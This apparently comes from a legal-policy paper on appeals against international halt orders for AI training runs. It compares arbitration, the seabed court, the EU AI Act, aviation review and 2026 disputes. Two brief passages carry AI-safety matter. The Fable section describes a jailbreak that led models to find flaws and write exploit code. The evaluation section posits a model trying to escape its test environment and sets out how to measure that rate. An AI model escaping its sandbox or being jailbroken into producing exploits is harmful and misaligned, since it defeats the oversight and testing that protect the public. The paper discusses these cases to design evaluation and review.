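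Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, trace this exception to the negotiations over the model text, where states debated whether arbitrators should decide disputes about possible diversion and chose not to weaken the agency's own power to judge non-compliance. By the time of the paper, the agency had reported six states to the Security Council (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), and none of these cases could have gone to arbitration.

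Nobody had used the arbitration clause for any other dispute either. Fisher and Mayhew think both sides have reasons to avoid it. If the agency lost, its credibility would suffer. A state that lost would look petulant, and one that won might encourage others to bring weak cases. Quiet diplomacy has usually seemed safer. A host state might also prefer diplomacy to challenging a halt order, which is another reason for a developer to want its own right to file.

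Paragraph 18 is closer to a halt order than paragraph 19, because it lets the Board demand action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, whether or not the state has started a dispute procedure. The exception in paragraph 22 does not mention such demands, so on the wording a state could comply at once and arbitrate afterwards. An AI treaty could adopt this rule for halt orders without weakening the body's power to act quickly.

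The model agreement has few provisions about money. Under paragraph 17, the state and the agency settle claims for damage caused by inspections "in accordance with international law", except for damage from a nuclear incident. Under paragraph 15, the agency repays extraordinary expenses that a state or its companies incur because of a specific request, but only if the agency agreed to do so in advance. A body that stopped a run in an emergency would be unlikely to have agreed to this beforehand.

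### The Seabed Authority and its court

Deep-sea mining has the most complete system for companies to appeal against an international body. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority control over mining of the seabed beyond national waters. A private company that wants to explore there needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority.

Article 162(2)(w) of the Convention lets the Authority's Council issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the regulations for exploring polymetallic nodules (mineral lumps on the ocean floor), the Secretary-General can take temporary measures until the Council decides, for at most ninety days. The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order, so nobody knows how closely a court would examine one.

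States that invest in seabed mining could block such an order. When the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a 1994 agreement that revised the system requires a two-thirds majority and allows a majority in any one of the Council's four voting chambers to defeat the decision. One chamber has four members, drawn from the eight states with the largest investments in seabed mining, so any three of its members could prevent the suspension of a contractor.

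A contractor that does receive an order can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. *Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions*, the part of the Convention on the Chamber's powers, opens it to states, the Authority and sponsored companies. Under Article 187, a contractor can sue over acts of the Authority that are directed at it or directly affect its legitimate interests. A company that has met the conditions for a contract can also sue if the Authority refuses it one. The AI equivalent would be a developer whose training run never receives approval.

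Under Article 18 of Annex III to the Convention, the Authority cannot carry out a suspension imposed as a penalty until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to use its remedies in court. Emergency orders are exempt and take effect at once. Under Article 22, the Authority must pay "the actual amount of damage" caused by its wrongful acts, less any share the contractor caused. Contractors are liable to the Authority on the same terms. Since liability requires a wrongful act, a contractor would probably get no compensation for an emergency order that was lawful but mistaken.

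Under Article 189, the judges cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion, substitute their own judgement for the Authority's or strike down its regulations. They can decide whether the Authority broke the contract or the Convention in an individual case, exceeded its powers or misused them. If an AI treaty combined these limits with the drafts' pause clause, a court could check whether the body had authority over the run but probably not whether the test results were "worrisome".

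No company tested the system for three decades, until two subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian mining firm, did so in June 2026. The subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold exploration contracts in the Pacific. In 2025 their parent had applied to the United States, which has not joined the Convention, for permission to mine in international waters. The Authority then asked its technical committee to look for possible breaches of contract, according to an AFP report in Terra Daily, *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. The two companies complained that the committee had singled them out without notice and that the Authority had never told them why. They asked the Chamber to stop the Authority from deciding against their contract extensions until it had corrected these faults.

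On 18 July the judges unanimously granted narrower measures, ordering the Authority to follow due process and to give each company enough information to answer meaningfully, according to a TMC (2026) press release that presents the outcome as a victory. They found that the companies plausibly had a right to know the case against them, to respond to it and to have an impartial procedure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Chamber thought a breach of that right might do harm that money could not adequately repair. The inquiry continued, according to Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026). The Authority's Council, which was in session at the time, extended the disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed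 exploration deal*. It is unclear whether the court order influenced the Council.

A developer could take some encouragement from this. The Chamber has no power over the Authority's discretion, but it still insisted on a fair procedure, and did so before the Authority had reached any decision. The orders are only provisional, though, and they concern an inquiry, which had not stopped anybody's work. They came 43 days after the filing, which ITLOS's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. v. International Seabed Authority* (2026) dates to 5 June. For the invented run, 43 days would cost about $310 million. ITLOS's *Jurisdiction* gives thirty days as the usual time for urgent measures and about two years for a final judgment.

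The sponsoring state has a secondary role in these cases. It receives notice and can make statements on either side, as Nauru did in writing, but it cannot veto the company's claim. It can still put indirect pressure on the company by threatening to withdraw its sponsorship, since the company would then have to find another sponsor or lose its contract. If an AI treaty required a sponsor, a developer whose government supported the halt could lose its right to sue when that government withdrew its sponsorship. A treaty could prevent this by basing the right to appeal on the developer's status on the day of the halt order.

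The Chamber's decisions have unusual legal force because every state in the Convention must enforce them like judgments of its own highest court, according to ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a host state that had joined it could not rely on an order the court had overturned to keep a run stopped.

A standing court can still fail if states stop appointing judges. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needed three members to hear a case, and each appointment required consensus among member governments. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one member was left. By contrast, states elect judges to the law of the sea tribunal by a two-thirds majority, so no single state can block appointments.

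### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to letting an authority above the national level halt an AI developer, although it is aimed at models on the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The developer could still keep training a successor. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious systemic risk. The Act's duties on such risks cover those that stem from a model's development, so this power might conceivably affect a training run, but Article 93 does not mention stopping one.

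The Act sets a low bar for a restriction, since the Commission need only consider it "necessary and appropriate". Only a request to reduce risk has a stricter condition, which is that an evaluation of the model must have raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

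A provider can challenge a restriction in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg through an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must file within two months of being notified. It can sue without any government's support, even if it is not European. The court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied EU law or misused its powers. It can change the amount of a fine but cannot replace a restriction with a milder one. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A claim for damages requires a separate action.

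The Commission's lawyers could first argue that a "request" cannot be challenged, because the EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects. That argument would probably fail, because a company can be fined for ignoring the request. If a decision is not addressed to them, other companies must normally also show that it concerns them directly and individually, and the courts interpret "individually" strictly. A business that had built its products on the withdrawn model would usually fail this test. The governments of EU member states can sue without showing any interest of their own.

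Article 93 has applied only since 2 August 2026. Annulment cases usually take well over a year, so a judgment on a restriction imposed under that article is unlikely before late 2027.

### The forums compared

The review panel and the use of a council to hear appeals against halt orders are both hypothetical. The other rows describe existing rules.

| Forum | Who may file | Who sits | What it may order | Main weakness |
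|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own council | Member states | State representatives | Anything the body itself could do, including lifting the halt | Rivals judge the appellant, and some members may hold a veto |
| Technical review panel | Developers, if the treaty allows it | Independent experts, ideally with a lawyer | Further tests, a narrower limit or an end to the halt | Few experts are independent, and rulings may be only advisory |
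| Arbitration under IAEA agreements | The state or the agency | Three arbitrators | A ruling that binds both sides | Findings of non-compliance are excluded |
| Arbitration by contract | The developer or the body | Arbitrators chosen under the agreed rules | A binding award, with interim measures | The body must have consented |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, the Authority and sponsored companies | Eleven judges | Damages, other remedies and provisional measures | The judges cannot review the Authority's discretion |
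| EU General Court | The provider and EU member states; others rarely | EU judges | Annulment of the decision | The court cannot substitute a milder restriction |

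## Whether the halt stays in force during an appeal, and how fast the appeal must run

A developer cannot get back the weeks it loses while waiting for a ruling, even if it wins the appeal. Whether the halt stays in force during the appeal may therefore matter more to the developer than who sits on the panel.

A treaty could give the appeal suspensory effect, meaning that filing it would suspend the halt at once, as is normal in German law. It could instead keep the halt in force but let the panel grant a stay on request, as most international courts can, usually called provisional measures. Or it could bar any suspension before the final decision, which is close to the American nuclear rule for orders with immediate effect.

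Whether the halt stays in force during an appeal determines who is harmed by delay. If the appeal suspends the halt, the run continues and the public bears any danger until the panel rules. If the halt stays in force, the developer pays for each day of deliberation, and the body that issued the order has little reason to hurry.

### The test for a stay

American federal courts use a four-part test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Applicants must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of harms favours them, and that a temporary order would serve the public interest. *Winter* concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that can stop a government from enforcing a decision and so has much the same effect as a stay. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Court held that the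 balance of harms and the public interest merge into one question when the government is the opponent.

A developer may find it hard to prove irreparable harm, because courts usually regard a financial loss as reparable when the winner can claim the money later. Under the two superintelligence drafts, the developer could answer that neither text provides for compensation and that national courts would probably refuse to hear a claim against an international body. A treaty that promised full compensation would weaken this argument, so developers would get fewer stays.

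The public interest is harder still. If the panel accepts the body's estimate of catastrophic danger, that danger will outweigh almost any commercial loss. The panel might then leave the halt in force even if the wrong official signed the order.

### The price of waiting

A simple formula compares the two risks. Keeping the halt in force for T days is worth its cost if

p × D > c × T

where p is the chance that the danger is real, D is the harm that the halt avoids, and c is the developer's daily loss. For the illustrative run, c is $7.2 million. A 5-day review costs $36 million, so at p = 1 per cent the harm must exceed $3.6 billion. A 30-day review costs $216 million and requires a harm above $21.6 billion. The table gives the smallest harm that would justify the halt at other values of p.

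| Chance that the danger is real | 5 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $36 billion | $216 billion | $432 billion |
| 1% | $3.6 billion | $21.6 billion | $43.2 billion |
| 10% | $360 million | $2.16 billion | $4.32 billion |

American officials estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. A 1 per cent chance of a loss that size would justify a halt of about fourteen days. At the same probability, a loss of $1 trillion would justify nearly four years. For someone who fears human extinction, the formula would justify an appeal of any length. But the formula only compares waiting with not waiting. If a panel can reach an equally reliable answer in five days as in thirty, the extra twenty-five days cost $180 million without improving the decision.

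D covers only the harm that could happen while the appeal is pending, for instance if somebody steals the model or the developer starts using it internally. It excludes later harm from the finished model, because a panel that finds the danger real can stop the run again. D may well grow with T. If it grows by a fixed amount each day, T drops out of the formula, and at p = 1 per cent the halt is worth its cost whenever an extra day of training adds more than $720 million of potential harm. The danger might instead jump when the model acquires some new ability, and nobody can reliably predict when that will happen.

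The two sides will also disagree about p. If the developer says 0.1 per cent and the body says 10 per cent, the harm needed to justify a five-day halt is $36 billion by the developer's estimate and $360 million by the body's. The appeal often has to settle that disagreement, so the formula cannot settle it in advance.

The daily loss of $7.2 million does not include the value of the lead a developer loses if a rival keeps training, which might be billions or almost nothing. The figure could also be too high, because if the order covers a single run, the developer may be able to use the chips for another model or to serve customers.

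### Aviation's five-day review

American aviation law provides for separate rulings on whether an order is urgent and whether it is right. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and can suspend or revoke their certificates. Holders appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, reproduced by omb.report, an appeal automatically puts the FAA's order on hold unless the FAA declares that an emergency requires the order to take effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask for a review of that declaration, and the Board has five days to decide. If it finds no such emergency, it must put the order on hold. Either way, it must decide the appeal itself within sixty days.

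Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Before that, an FAA declaration of emergency was enough to keep the order in force during the appeal.

The Board's rules in the eCFR set out a short procedure for meeting the deadline. The holder can petition by letter, and the FAA has two days to file a reply limited to rebuttal. A single judge rules without a hearing, assuming that the facts alleged in the order are true and deciding whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise aviation safety. Both sides can submit evidence on whether the emergency declaration was appropriate. Neither can appeal the ruling to the full Board, which explained in a 2003 notice on govinfo that several layers of review would be hard to fit into five days.

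The main case moves almost as quickly. The FAA files its complaint within three days of receiving the appeal or of the emergency ruling, whichever is later, and the holder answers within five. Unlike the parties to a challenge against an immediate nuclear order, the two sides can demand documents from each other. The judge must hold the hearing within thirty days of the appeal, and announces a decision at the end of the hearing. The losing side has two days to appeal to the full Board. An appeal by the FAA suspends a judge's decision in the holder's favour, which appears to leave the emergency order in force until the Board rules.

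Most hearings last one or two days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Holders must surrender their certificates as the order directs, but they can waive the accelerated deadlines if they need longer to prepare. A developer might want the same option if its best evidence was an evaluation that took two months to run.

On this timetable, a developer that petitioned on the second day would know by the seventh whether it could resume training, at a cost of about $50 million in chip time. The judge could work this quickly because no one would have to repeat the test before the initial ruling. The judge would assume that the reported result was correct and decide whether a few more weeks of training would be dangerous. That would suit a developer that accepts the result but disputes its urgency, but one whose entire case is that the test was faulty would probably have to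 wait for the main hearing.

### Euratom and detained ships

Under the treaty that set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whether a decision stays in force during an appeal depends on the type of decision. Where Article 157 applies, a contested decision stays in force unless the Court of Justice suspends it (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). The EU's general rule is the same, so a provider that challenged a restriction under the AI Act would have to ask the court to suspend it.

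Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) reverses this rule for companies that break Euratom's controls on nuclear material. In increasing order of severity, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends any of these sanctions, but the Commission or a member state concerned can ask the Court to order immediate enforcement.

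So a company can keep its uranium while it appeals, unless someone persuades a judge that waiting is unsafe. An AI treaty could copy this rule for penalties, such as those for a developer that files a report late. The rule is a weaker model for emergency halts, because sanctions under Article 83 are for breaches of obligations and do not require immediate danger. These articles also set no deadline for a ruling on immediate enforcement, and a short delay matters more if a training run is still going.

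Under the law of the sea, a coastal state that detains a foreign ship for certain offences, such as illegal fishing, must release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it does not, and the two states cannot agree on a court within ten days, the state where the ship is registered can take the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea or authorise someone to do so on its behalf. The Tribunal decides only on release, and the coastal state's courts can still try the alleged offence and fine the owner.

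The Tribunal's rules, quoted in an ITLOS press release, require a hearing within fifteen days, counted from the first working day after the application arrives. Each side normally gets one day. The judges must then deliver their judgment within fourteen days of the end of the hearing. If they order release, they also set the amount and form of the bond, according to ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*. The ten-day wait and about thirty days of proceedings would cost the illustrative run around $288 million.

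The bond works because the coastal state mainly risks losing a fine, which the bond can replace. A bond cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, but a developer could still post one against a narrower risk, such as breaking the conditions under which the panel let it resume training. The developer would forfeit the bond if it trained past an agreed compute limit or used the new model internally before the final ruling.

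Claims for money take much longer than claims for release. In May 2026, a chamber of the Tribunal awarded the Marshall Islands more than $12 million in damages over the tanker *Heroic Idun*, which Equatorial Guinea had detained in 2022. The sum included $5.9 million for lost hire, according to Reed Smith's *Landmark ITLOS judgment in the M/T Heroic Idun (No. 2) case*. The chamber also awarded the amount of the fine on the ship's master. Investment arbitrations usually take years too, so neither kind of claim can replace an early decision on whether the halt should stay in force.

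### The offshore wind orders

Since April 2025, the Trump administration has repeatedly stopped work on half-built American wind farms. The developers had no special emergency procedure, so the cases give some idea of how quickly ordinary courts can deal with a halt to an expensive project.

The first order stopped Empire Wind, off New York, on 16 April 2025. The government argued that the previous administration had approved the project without enough analysis. The Norwegian developer, Equinor, put its losses at about $50 million a week, or $7.1 million a day. That is almost exactly the assumed daily cost of the illustrative run. Equinor threatened to abandon the project but did not sue. The government lifted the order on 19 May, after talks with New York's governor, and no judge ever ruled on whether it was lawful. At Equinor's rate, the 33-day halt would have cost about $236 million.

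On 22 August 2025, the government stopped Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete, citing unspecified national security concerns. Its Danish developer, Ørsted, sued, as did Rhode Island and Connecticut, which had contracts to receive the power. Judge Royce Lamberth granted a preliminary injunction on 22 September, and work resumed.

Three months later, on 22 December, the government tried again with a broader order, suspending the leases of all five wind farms under construction in federal waters, including Revolution Wind and Empire Wind. It cited a classified report about turbines interfering with military radar and said it needed time to see whether the developers could reduce the risk. According to *UPDATED*, a law firm's account of the litigation (Roggenkamp, 2026), the developers objected that the Defense Department had taken part in approving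 the projects.

Ørsted's lawyer told Judge Lamberth that the delay was costing Revolution Wind about $1.44 million a day, according to Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026). A bigger problem was that a specialised installation ship was due to leave for other work on 22 February, and installing the last seven of the project's 65 turbines would take at least 41 days. Lamberth granted a second injunction on 12 January, exactly 41 days before the ship was due to leave. If he had taken another week, the project could not have installed all the turbines in time.

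Lamberth accepted that the government could suspend work for national security reasons, but only in an emergency and only if no lesser measure would prevent the harm. He was "not persuaded that any such emergency exists in this case". Officials had learned of the new classified information in November but had not acted on it until 22 December. The government had also failed to explain why it needed a complete stop while it looked for ways to reduce the risk, or why it had changed its position on the project, according to KIOS's *Offshore wind developer prevails in U.S. court* (2026).

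An AI body could face the same objection. If it waited a month to act on an alarming test result, it would struggle to justify refusing the developer another week of training while a panel considered the case.

Empire Wind and Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind won injunctions later that week, and Vineyard Wind won one by the end of January. Sunrise Wind, another Ørsted project, won its injunction on 2 February. Its losses exceeded $1 million a day, but Lamberth based his finding of irreparable harm on the likely loss of specialised ships. One ship might have left the American market by 6 February, which would have caused what he called a "cascade of delays", according to Offshore's *US district court judge rules that Sunrise Wind can resume construction* (2026).

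The table covers the four halts with the clearest dates and daily losses. Each total is the developer's own figure for daily losses multiplied by the length of the halt.

| Project | Order | End of halt | Days | Claimed loss per day | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind | 16 April 2025 | 19 May 2025, lifted by the government | 33 | $7.1 million | $236 million |
| Revolution Wind | 22 August 2025 | 22 September 2025, by injunction | 31 | $2.3 million | $71 million |
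| Revolution Wind | 22 December 2025 | 12 January 2026, by injunction | 21 | $1.44 million | $30 million |
| Sunrise Wind | 22 December 2025 | 2 February 2026, by injunction | 42 | Over $1 million | Over $42 million |

The injunctions therefore took three to six weeks from the date of the order. A halt of that length would cost the illustrative run between $151 million and $302 million. The ships also show that daily losses are not always constant. A halt may cost a steady amount for weeks and then suddenly much more because a contractor leaves. A developer whose lease on a chip cluster is about to expire could face the same kind of jump, so a panel should know when the lease expires.

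Even a timely injunction may not restore the original schedule. By August 2026, Revolution Wind had installed only 61 of its 65 turbines, three more than in January, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Renews Battle to Upend US Offshore Wind-Farm Developments* (2026). It sent its first power to the grid in March and started commercial operations in October (Ørsted, 2026).

The dispute continued after two injunctions. On 9 October 2026, in a case brought by an environmental group, the Justice Department asked a court to send Revolution Wind's construction approval back to the Interior Department for another review, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Targets Fourth Offshore Wind Project for Remand* reports that the government has made similar requests about three projects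 that have approval but have not started construction.

A stay of one halt order would achieve little if the body could issue another the next day. A treaty could require new evidence for a second order against the same run, or at least send that order straight to the panel that suspended the first.

### A sample timetable

The following timetable for a training halt is illustrative, and no draft treaty contains it. The two-day petition and five-day ruling come from aviation, but the main case gets less time than it does there. The order takes effect immediately, and the panel can stay it on request. The costs are based on the illustrative run's $7.2 million a day.

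| Day | Step | Chip time lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The halt takes effect. The body gives the developer its reasons, test materials and logs, and both sides preserve a copy of the checkpoint | None |
| 2 | Deadline for the developer to appeal and request a stay. Independent experts start rerunning the evaluation | $14.4 million |
| 4 | The body replies | $28.8 million |
| 7 | One panel member decides whether the halt stays in force | $50.4 million |
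| 14 | The experts report to both sides | $100.8 million |
| 17–18 | The full panel holds a hearing | $129.6 million |
| 21 | The panel confirms, changes or lifts the order | $151.2 million |
| 23 | Deadline for either side to appeal on a point of law | $165.6 million |
| 35 | Final ruling | $252 million |

At p = 1 per cent, keeping the halt in force until the panel rules on day 21 would be worth the cost if the harm avoided exceeded $15.1 billion. If the ruling came on day 35, the harm avoided would have to exceed $25.2 billion. A developer that won a stay on day 7 would lose only $50.4 million, although the panel might attach conditions to the stay, such as a cap on training compute, inspectors on site and no internal use of the new model.

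The treaty would also need a rule for missed deadlines. If the halt continued by default, the body would gain from every delay, but if it lapsed on day 21, a developer could try to delay the ruling past that date by withholding the checkpoint. The treaty could let the halt lapse on day 21 unless the panel had ruled, and extend that deadline by a day for each day of delay the developer caused. The superintelligence drafts have no such safeguard, since their 36-hour and 5-day limits do not bind the Council.

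### Rerunning the evaluation in twelve days

The timetable gives the experts twelve days to repeat the test that led to the order. Whether that is enough depends mostly on the kind of test.

If the body stopped the run because the model tried to break out of its test environment, and the developer claims this was a fluke, the experts could repeat the test many times and count the attempts. If they see none in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. They would need about 300 trials without an attempt to show a rate below one in a hundred, and about 3,000 to show a rate below one in a thousand.

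If each trial takes eight hours and the experts can run 100 copies of the model at once, 300 trials take one day and 3,000 take ten. The larger test would just fit into the twelve days, with two left for preparation and the report. The halted cluster could probably run far more copies at once, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to slow the test.

Human judgement might slow the appeal. If a specialist had to spend an hour reading the record of each trial, twenty specialists working eight-hour days would need almost nineteen days to read the records of 3,000 trials. The experts could score the easy cases automatically and read only a sample, but the two sides would have to agree on the scoring rules first, or the hearing could turn into an argument about how the experts scored the trials.

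The halt order could also make the rerun impossible. Experts need to run the checkpoint to test it, which uses chips but does not train the model further. Scher and colleagues envisage monitoring that can tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, so an order could forbid training but still allow the tests. A complete power-off would stop the tests too, unless the experts could move the checkpoint to another secure facility.

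Some evaluations would take too long to repeat within the deadlines. Researchers studying whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work have to recruit people, train them in safety and wait for their experiments to finish, which can take months. By day 21, the panel could only check the original study's data and methods. Aviation's option to waive the deadlines would let the developer wait for a new study, but the developer would probably do so only if it had won a stay or found other work for the chips.

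## Reasons, secret evidence and how closely a panel should check the decision

A developer could get a prompt appeal and still lose because nobody told it why its run was stopped, or because the panel accepted the body's account of the danger without checking it. Both problems arose in 2026, when the US government acted twice against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The closer precedent for an international order halting training is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which cut off access to the company's two newest models. That order was national, however, and concerned who could use finished models.

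### The Fable and Mythos order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence "until further notice" to give either model to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

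The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's more alarming account, using statements by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. On this account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks's statements present the export controls that followed as a reluctant last resort.

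Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It gave details on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then asked eight other models to produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight did. If that is right, the order denied attackers very little. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted to win the dispute, but a review panel could have checked the result within days by giving the same prompts to the same eight models.

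### What Anthropic could have appealed against, and to whom

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

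The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas his order covered all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by answering a foreigner's prompts, because the user never receives the model's weights (its parameters). The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

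Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. Lutnick had signed this order himself, so Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule his own boss. The order remains in force unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, and he can refuse a hearing. He must decide within "a reasonable time" and explain his decision in writing. Anthropic might therefore have received no written reasons until its appeal was rejected.

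Courts offered little more. Congress has exempted export controls from the main statute people use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, as the text on GovInfo shows. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. If the evidence was classified, the government could have shown it to the judge alone. Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

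The appeal rules do not provide for compensation, and Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions no payment. Any claim for money would have needed another legal basis.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

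The order lasted eighteen days. A halt that long would have cost the illustrative training run about $130 million in chip time. A developer losing money at that rate will usually bargain rather than appeal, and then nobody rules on whether the order was justified. In July the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

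A treaty could prevent much of this by requiring written reasons on the day of the halt. The body should have to identify the test result it relies on, the harm it wants to prevent, the milder measures it rejected and what the developer must do to resume. The American regulator stated the conditions for restarting the reactors it shut in March 1979, whereas Lutnick's letter included no such conditions.

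### The Pentagon case

Anthropic's other dispute, with the Pentagon, did reach the courts. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most of this but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. In early March he formally designated it as one under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

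In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command.

Two weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stay the other designation, although the judges thought that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A halted developer could expect the same reasoning from a panel told of a possible catastrophe. The judges did speed up the case, and in the D.C. Circuit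 order they told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them.

The Pentagon's case had rested largely on the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model already running on military systems, but the government later dropped that claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Lin noted that this left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company. The only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials produced after taking two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public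 criticism and had unlawfully denied it a hearing beforehand.

On 25 September the Washington court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges in the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. They excused the lack of an earlier hearing because the matter was urgent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions was the kind of risk the statute covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

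The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference, and the Washington judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the Californian result. But the courts also disagreed about whether the missing hearing mattered. Lin held that the procedural errors had done harm. The Washington majority thought they had not, because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That would be a bad rule for a treaty, because an official who has already made up his mind can always say that a hearing would have made no difference. The right to a hearing would then be weakest for developers whose cases had been prejudged.

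For now Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, so the Pentagon can still bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The Washington appeals court took four weeks to rule on the stay and more than six months to decide the case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

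### Three standards of review

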